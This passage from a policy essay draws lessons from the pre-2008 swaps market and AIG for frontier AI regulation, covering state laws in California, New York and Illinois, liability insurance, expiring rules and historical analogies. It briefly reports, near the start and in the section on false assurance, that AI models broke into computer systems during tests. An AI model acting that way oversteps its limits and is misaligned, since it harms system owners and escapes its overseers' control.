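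The weakest part is the definition of an incident. The theft of a model or a loss of control over one counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If foreign spies copied a frontier model and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would not have to tell California. The break-ins that Anthropic's models carried out during tests probably fall outside the definition too. Regulators would learn most from these cases. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots report near misses, so that hazards can be studied before they cause a crash.

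New York's RAISE Act closely resembles California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both states require the same frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But New York requires incident reports within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and large developers must pay towards the cost of supervising them, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50 (2026).

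New York also requires large developers to register by filing a disclosure statement every two years, and it lets the supervising office consider further reporting duties, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Congress declined to take either step for swaps in 2000. The office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which absorbed the insurance department that had decided in 2000 that some credit default swaps were outside its authority. But the law's final text dropped the outside audits that earlier drafts had required, MultiState notes.

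Illinois kept independent audits in SB 315, which was signed in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027. Large developers must undergo one every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes SB 315 as the first state law to require such audits.

AIG's history gives some support for requiring audits. In November 2007 its accountants, PricewaterhouseCoopers, warned its executives that the company might have a serious weakness in managing these risks, and the following February AIG disclosed a weakness in valuing its swaps. The warning came well before the rescue, but about two years after AIG had sold most of the dangerous swaps. Accountants also had professional standards to measure AIG against, while AI auditors have few and have been given until 2028 by Illinois to develop some.

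### Insurance as a substitute for capital

A capital rule discourages a bank from making risky promises, but an AI developer makes no promises to the strangers its model might hurt. The obvious substitute is liability law, which lets the injured sue, but it does not adequately cover the largest harms.

Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets, and its model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The average harm is $100 million a year. The owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so their average loss is $10 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $30 million a year would prevent far more harm than it cost, but the owners would lose money by paying for it, even if courts held the company liable for every dollar of harm.

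Now suppose a law requires the company to insure the first $40 billion of harm. A fair premium would be at least $40 million a year without the safeguard, and close to nothing with it, so the safeguard pays for itself. (All of these figures are invented.)

This works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard is any good. Insurers price car insurance well because they have seen millions of accidents, but they have seen no AI catastrophes. An insurer that guessed wrong could be unable to pay what it owed, as AIG was in 2008, so a compulsory scheme would also have to regulate insurers' reserves.

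One model is a law dating from 1957 that requires American nuclear operators to buy $500 million of private insurance for each reactor site. If an accident costs more, all the operators share the extra bill, up to a total of around $16 billion. This gives each company a financial reason to care how carefully the others run their plants, an incentive missing from the AI companies' White House accord. But the law also caps what operators owe, so the public bears the risk of any larger loss.

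Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed another approach in 2024. Courts normally make a company pay for the harm it did. Weil would let them add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that a developer had risked a much larger one, too large for it to pay for. This works only if a smaller accident happens first and a jury can estimate how likely the larger one was.

### Rules that expire or tighten by themselves

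Officials who aren't sure whether a market needs rules can write an exemption that ends on a set date. In 2000, Congress could have excluded swaps from the Commodity Exchange Act for five years and guaranteed that any swap signed in that time would stay enforceable. The exclusion would have come up for renewal in December 2005, just as AIG was deciding to stop insuring new subprime CDOs. That would have been a good time for a review, but the year was calm and the market was booming, so Congress might well have renewed the exclusion without much thought.

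Such deadlines have a poor record in this field. In 2019 the SEC said it would temporarily not enforce some of its swap-reporting rules. The relief was due to start expiring in November 2025, but in April 2025, when market participants were relying on it, the SEC extended it to November 2029.

Congress has also let its own deadlines pass. It is supposed to renew the CFTC's authorisation every few years and review the agency's powers when it does. The last authorisation expired in 2013, and Congress has kept funding the agency without a new one. When an earlier authorisation expired in 2000, Congress did review the CFTC's powers over swaps, and took most of them away.

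Rules that tighten on a schedule have the same problem. When the CFTC defined a swap dealer, it exempted firms with less than $8 billion of dealing a year, and the limit was due to fall to $3 billion. The CFTC postponed the change twice and cancelled it in 2018. A review with good data can justify a lighter rule, and the CFTC had a decent reason in this case, because its new data showed that the lower limit would bring in many more firms but very little more trading.

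The most important detail in any of these designs is therefore what happens if nobody acts. If an exemption expires unless an agency publishes its reasons for renewing it, inaction leads to more oversight, and the industry has a motive to supply the evidence for renewal. A rule that expires unless Congress renews it has the opposite effect, because inaction reduces oversight.

Thresholds also let regulators act under uncertainty, by imposing a duty only once a company or model reaches a certain size. They cost little to apply, but they measure size rather than danger. Regulators who relied on notional amounts would have focused on AIG's safest swaps. Computing power has a similar flaw, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year (an invented rate), a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take about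 a ninth of that in 2028, and a developer could match it without coming under the California or New York laws.

California's legislators anticipated this problem. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. A busy legislature can ignore the recommendations as easily as Congress ignored the CFTC's authorisation. The European Commission, by contrast, can adjust the EU's computing threshold itself.

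### Can light rules do harm?

Some critics think that weak rules are worse than none, because people then believe that somebody is in charge. The history of AIG partly supports this. European regulators left AIG to the OTS, which did not understand AIG's swaps. GAO's 1994 proposal also became less urgent after six securities firms volunteered to report. O'Malia made the same complaint about Title VII, warning that nobody should be "under the illusion" that reporting rules had improved the CFTC's surveillance.

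A developer can truthfully say that it complies with SB 53, California's frontier AI law, when it has only followed a plan that it wrote itself. The law does little to prevent a poor plan, and a developer can change a plan it finds inconvenient as long as it publishes its reasons within 30 days. Customers and legislators may take compliance to mean that the state has checked the model, when no official has tested it.

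But having no rules also gave false assurance, as did the Working Group's 1999 finding of "no compelling evidence". A light rule at least leaves a record that outsiders can use to argue for a stronger one. The risk of false assurance is greatest when a rule produces a reassuring document that nobody checks, so audits like those in Illinois would reduce it more than longer frameworks would.

In California, individual AI incident reports are exempt from the public records law, so the public will have to rely on a yearly anonymised summary. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Because of how the law defines an incident, a summary could list none even if spies had stolen a frontier model and other models had broken into computer systems that year, as long as nobody was hurt.

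## Where does the comparison between derivatives and AI fail?

Several people who know financial regulation well have drawn lessons from it for AI, and their lessons conflict. The most systematic attempt is a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Paech and Cohen (2026), in *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, used case studies from the 2008 crisis and from digital finance to identify six problems that financial regulators faced and that digital regulators now share:

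- Companies know more than their supervisors.
- Supervisors may fail to recognise a danger to the whole system.
- Rules have trouble keeping up with new products.
- Business practices become harder to change the longer regulators wait.
- It is hard to make rules effective.
- Countries have to coordinate.

Paech and Cohen concluded that digital regulation will need resources on the scale of the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis. In *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, a blog post for Oxford's law faculty, Paech added that rules should depend on what a product does, regardless of what people call it. That would have helped with swaps, whose legality depended on whether a court would call them futures.

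Steele thinks financial history leaves only a narrow role for self-regulation. Gruver (2026), a retired Goldman Sachs partner, looks back to the same stock-market laws of the 1930s in *FDR’s lesson for AI regulation*, but wants a self-regulatory body to take the lead, with the government at a distance. Dan Berkovitz, a former CFTC commissioner, drew the lesson that Congress usually passes big financial laws only after a crisis, according to Norm Ai's *Lessons Learned from Financial Services Regulation for the Era of Advanced AI* (2026). Peters (2026), in the risk and regulation newsletter *Perspective on Risk*, also discusses frameworks for regulating AI and their parallels with finance.

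The comparison with finance applies most directly when banks themselves use AI. Paech points out that banks increasingly depend on a handful of companies for AI models and computing power, so trouble at one supplier could spread to many banks. Banks that use the same model might also all sell at the same time, much as LTCM's bets in different countries all went wrong together. But most fears about frontier AI don't involve banks, and for those the differences between derivatives and AI matter a great deal.

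### An old law and a missing one

Swaps needed an exemption because an existing law might have made them illegal. No comparable federal law covers frontier AI, so Congress can leave developers alone by doing nothing.

One of the better arguments for the 2000 Act was that it protected derivatives contracts from a law written for commodity futures, and AI developers don't need that kind of protection. AI regulation is also harder to start. Born had an agency and a staff, and could amend an existing exemption if most of her fellow commissioners agreed, while supporters of federal AI rules have to get a bill through both houses of Congress and past the president.

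A new law could have definitions that suit AI, but if it were badly worded, it could also accidentally cover a product that nobody has invented yet. Congress made this mistake in 1974, when it thought it was writing a modern definition and covered swaps by accident.

Until Congress acts, states may be able to use tools from financial regulation. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. More states would then have the information, though none would gain more power to act on it.

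### Harm that money can't repair

AIG's losses were enormous, but they were measurable and the government could cover them. By the end of 2012 the government had recovered all the money it put into AIG, plus a profit of about $22.7 billion. The people who lost jobs and homes in the crisis were not repaid like this, so even financial harm is only partly reversible.

Some of the harms that people fear from AI could not be reversed. If spies copy a frontier model, its developer can't take back the copy. Central banks can help contain a financial crisis by lending, but if someone used a model to start an epidemic, the deaths would be permanent. A bad swap also expires eventually, while a model that anyone can download may stay in circulation indefinitely.

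AI could do irreversible harm, which is a reason to act earlier than officials did with swaps, because regulators can't count on learning from the first disaster. But it also makes the right amount of regulation much harder to work out. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule costs $2 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. If the disaster would do $150 billion of harm, the rule saves an average of $750 million a year, which is less than it costs. If the disaster would do $1 trillion of harm, the rule saves an average of $5 billion a year, which is far more than it costs. Nobody knows how much harm an AI catastrophe would do, and a large enough guess can justify almost any rule.

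Some lost benefits are irreversible too. If a rule delays a new medicine by two years, patients it could have saved will die in the meantime. Financial regulators rarely faced that kind of loss, which is a good reason to prefer rules that collect information over rules that stop research.

### A public that is paying attention

Few voters in 2000 had heard of a swap, and no well-funded group opposed the bill. Many people now use AI and have strong opinions about it, which makes a quiet exemption much less likely, as the Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 against a ban on state AI laws suggests.

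Public attention can also push politicians to intervene too much. Gruver cites a June 2026 proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to give the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies. Nobody in Washington proposed anything similar for swap dealers in 1998.

People also tend to focus on what they can see. Parents notice when a chatbot gives a child bad advice, but they can't see what an unreleased model does inside a laboratory. The public may know no more about the most dangerous AI systems than it knew about AIG's swaps in 2005.

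### Companies that ask for rules

Swap dealers fought the CFTC, while some leading AI developers have asked for legislation. In *AI Has a Frankenstein Dilemma*, Webster (2026) asks why AI's creators want Washington to write rules for their laboratories, and why their plan benefits the companies already ahead. Gruver suspects that the leading companies want regulation because it would protect them from new competitors.

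That suspicion is reasonable for some rules. A licence that takes three years to get would hurt a start-up far more than it would hurt Google. The suspicion is less convincing for laws such as California's, whose heavier duties fall only on large developers. Gruver's alternative is open to the same suspicion, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already planning their own standards body in September 2026.

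A company can easily have both concern and self-interest, and the two are hard to tell apart. The details of what it supports are more informative than its general statements. A developer takes more of a risk by backing outside inspections, or penalties that would hit it first, than by backing a rule it already follows, which requires it to give up very little.

A self-interested argument can be correct. The futures exchanges had a business reason for wanting swaps regulated in 1993, but they were right that legal certainty and supervision were separate questions. Support from AI developers makes a law easier to pass, but Congress would still need advice from people the companies don't pay.

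### How fast is fast?

AI models improve within months, so detailed rules go out of date faster for AI than they did for swaps. But exemptions go out of date too. Credit default swaps were a small part of the market when Congress excluded financial swaps in 2000, and the exclusion still covered them after they had grown enormously.

Delay has a similar effect. By May 2026, according to Paech, lawmakers had agreed to postpone the European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems. Systems that companies put into use before the new deadlines are exempt, so each extra year of delay adds more systems that the rules may never cover.

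In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of the technology is a poor guide to the speed of its effects on society, which they expect to depend more on how quickly people and organisations adapt. For example, AI may find promising drugs sooner, while clinical trials still take years. They want to ask how to make drug testing faster and more efficient, rather than assume that AI will eliminate clinical trials or that the trials can never change.

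Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by two of the same writers, had set out the basic view a year and a half earlier. It compared AI to electricity and the internet, and argued that in fields where mistakes can kill, people adopt AI long after its invention. The 2026 essay adds that AI does much better on tasks where a computer can check the answer than on open-ended ones. When the group had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. This doesn't contradict METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, because that estimate was about well-specified tasks.

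If Kapoor and colleagues are right, governments have more time than the pace of new model releases suggests, at least for rules about hospitals, schools and offices. Their argument is less reassuring about misuse, because a criminal breaking into a computer system doesn't have to retrain a workforce or get a committee's approval. Adoption can also be fast. The notional amount of credit default swaps grew ninefold between the end of 2004 and the end of 2007, because the main users were a small number of rich firms that already knew how to trade them.

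The essay mainly proposes managing risk through resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm when a safeguard fails. Kapoor and colleagues expect powerful models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely only on making each model safe. The 2008 financial crisis offers some support for this. If banks had held more capital, they could have survived more of their losses whatever the cause, and no official would have needed to predict which product would go wrong. It is less clear what the equivalent of capital would be against an engineered disease, though stocks of vaccines and protective equipment are a start.

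Paech sees another reason why AI may be harder to regulate than finance. After 2008, supervisors could agree that they wanted stability, but governments disagree about whether digital regulation should serve privacy, competition, free expression or innovation. This is true of the digital economy as a whole, the subject of the OECD paper. The problem is probably smaller for frontier AI, because almost everyone wants to prevent a catastrophe and they disagree mainly about how likely one is.

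### A case that people chose because it ended badly

People compare AI with derivatives because of what happened in 2008. If AIG had survived and the market had stayed calm, few people would now be reading Born's testimony. The comparison is therefore unreliable evidence of how often light regulation goes wrong.

Suppose governments leave 30 new industries alone and regulate 10 from the start, and that a tenth of each group ends in disaster. That makes three disasters among the industries they left alone and one among those they regulated. A historian who studies only the four disasters will find that governments had left three of those industries alone, and may well blame the lack of rules. But an industry was just as likely to end in disaster with rules as without them. (The figures are invented.)

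The remedy is to look at cases that people remember for other reasons. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with four technologies. Three of them make a useful set with swaps:

| Technology | Early policy in the United States | Usual verdict | What people dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps | The government left them mostly alone | Bad | How much the exemption added to the 2008 crisis |
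| The internet | The government paid for early research, then let companies lead | Good | Whether restraint caused the success, and what it cost |
| Encryption | The government restricted exports | Bad | Whether the restrictions protected national security |
| Gene splicing | Scientists paused some experiments, then worked under guidelines | Good | Whether the experiments were ever very dangerous |

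Restraint and early limits have each succeeded in some cases and failed in others, so neither policy always works. Four cases can't show which one usually works, and they aren't a random sample. Vermeer chose the technologies partly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI.

### The internet in 1997

On 1 July 1997 the Clinton administration published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, whose first principle was that the private sector should lead. The administration wanted governments to avoid unnecessary restrictions on online business and to keep any necessary laws simple and predictable. Ten months later, members of the administration made much the same argument against Born.

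Many people credit this policy with the success of American internet companies. Vermeer writes that the early internet "might represent a best-case scenario" for private leadership of a technology. Anyone who rejects Summers's warnings about innovation because of AIG has to explain why similar warnings seem to have been right about the internet.

It is open to dispute, though, whether the 1997 policy deserves credit for the internet's growth. The Defense Department had funded much of the early research, so the internet is hardly an example of government staying out. In 1996 Congress also deliberately gave websites a legal advantage by protecting them from most lawsuits over what their users posted. And the internet was already growing very fast before the 1997 policy.

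Restraint also had drawbacks. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection, asked Congress for a law on online privacy because too few websites were protecting their visitors' data voluntarily. Congress didn't pass one. Vermeer also notes that a different design for internet addresses might have made it harder for authoritarian governments to censor the web, but doesn't claim that more government control would have been better overall.

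Vermeer links this to the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they can't yet see what it will do, and by the time they can, it is hard to change. The swap market fits this pattern well, and AI may too, but the dilemma doesn't show whether officials should risk regulating too early or too late.

Regulatory restraint worked better for the internet than for swaps partly because the failure of a big swap dealer could cause other firms to fail, whereas when an early website failed, its investors lost their money and its users went elsewhere. Some frontier AI products resemble those early websites, but some possible AI failures resemble AIG's, so a policy that suits one part of the industry may be wrong for another.

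### When early rules did harm

The history of encryption is a warning for anyone who wants to restrict AI. Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. For about two decades the United States classed it as a munition, because the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, feared losing its ability to read them. Companies generally couldn't sell strong encryption abroad unless the authorities had a way to get the key.

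Vermeer finds some evidence that American software companies lost business to foreign rivals, while the foreigners the NSA worried about most could still get strong encryption. The controls also damaged security at home, because engineers built weak "export-grade" options into technical standards, and researchers were still finding security holes linked to them in 2023. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded in a 1996 report that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. The government dropped most of the controls within a few years.

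Encryption is closer to AI than swaps are in one respect, because people can copy both encryption software and AI models and send them across a border in minutes. The export controls that the government imposed on Anthropic's models in June 2026 could be hard to enforce for the same reason. But encryption controls may have been judged too harshly. Vermeer thinks they very likely slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, which was their purpose. Their benefits are also harder to measure than the sales businesses lost, because the value of whatever the NSA learned in the meantime is mostly secret.

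Gene-edited crops are a second example. In 2018 the European Union's highest court ruled that a 2001 law on genetically modified organisms covered plants made with newer gene-editing methods, although those methods didn't exist when the law was written. Many plant scientists said the law's slow and expensive approvals kept useful crops out of European fields. Critics answered that edits can have unintended effects and that farmers and shoppers should be able to avoid edited crops. In December 2025 negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament agreed to exempt many edited plants from most of the 2001 rules.

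An old definition caused the same trouble for swaps. In both cases legislators could have narrowed the definition and kept some oversight, so the example supports the warnings about badly fitting rules better than it supports having no rules.

Early oversight worked better for gene splicing than for derivatives. In the early 1970s scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some worried that a modified microbe might escape and cause cancer. Scientists voluntarily paused the riskiest experiments, then met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed to resume under safety restrictions. The scientists who set the limits understood the work and could relax them as the evidence improved. But they were not racing to sell a product, and university researchers could accept a short pause more easily than companies with billions of dollars at stake.

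### What one case can support

A historical case can be useful for thinking about AI even when the technologies are very different. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and found that cautionary lessons don't need a close match and that the differences can be instructive. For instance, inspectors can count uranium but would struggle to count copies of a program, so a nuclear-style treaty for AI would need to count something else, such as computer chips.

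Hatz's review left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so it mostly includes people who had found the comparison useful. It is therefore better evidence of how researchers use analogies than of whether their conclusions are right. Hatz also reports that some of those researchers acknowledged they had only one history to study and could not rerun it with a different decision.

The causes of the 2008 crisis are still in dispute, and nobody can know what would have happened if regulators' 1998 questions about derivatives had led to rules. One case can't show how likely light regulation of AI is to end badly, or whether AI rules would be worth their cost.

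The derivatives case can still disprove a sweeping claim, such as the idea that expert parties with money at stake will always demand enough protection. AIG's counterparties included some of the most sophisticated banks in the world, yet AIG owed them billions of dollars of collateral on the day of the rescue.

The case can also show why an argument failed, which is more useful for AI than knowing only that it did. The claim that swap traders would police one another failed because traders could not see a counterparty's other contracts and had no reason to count the harm its failure would do to strangers. An official who hears that customers will keep AI developers careful can ask what those customers are able to see and who would be harmed if they are wrong. The answers might be better for AI than they were for swaps, but they have to come from evidence about AI.
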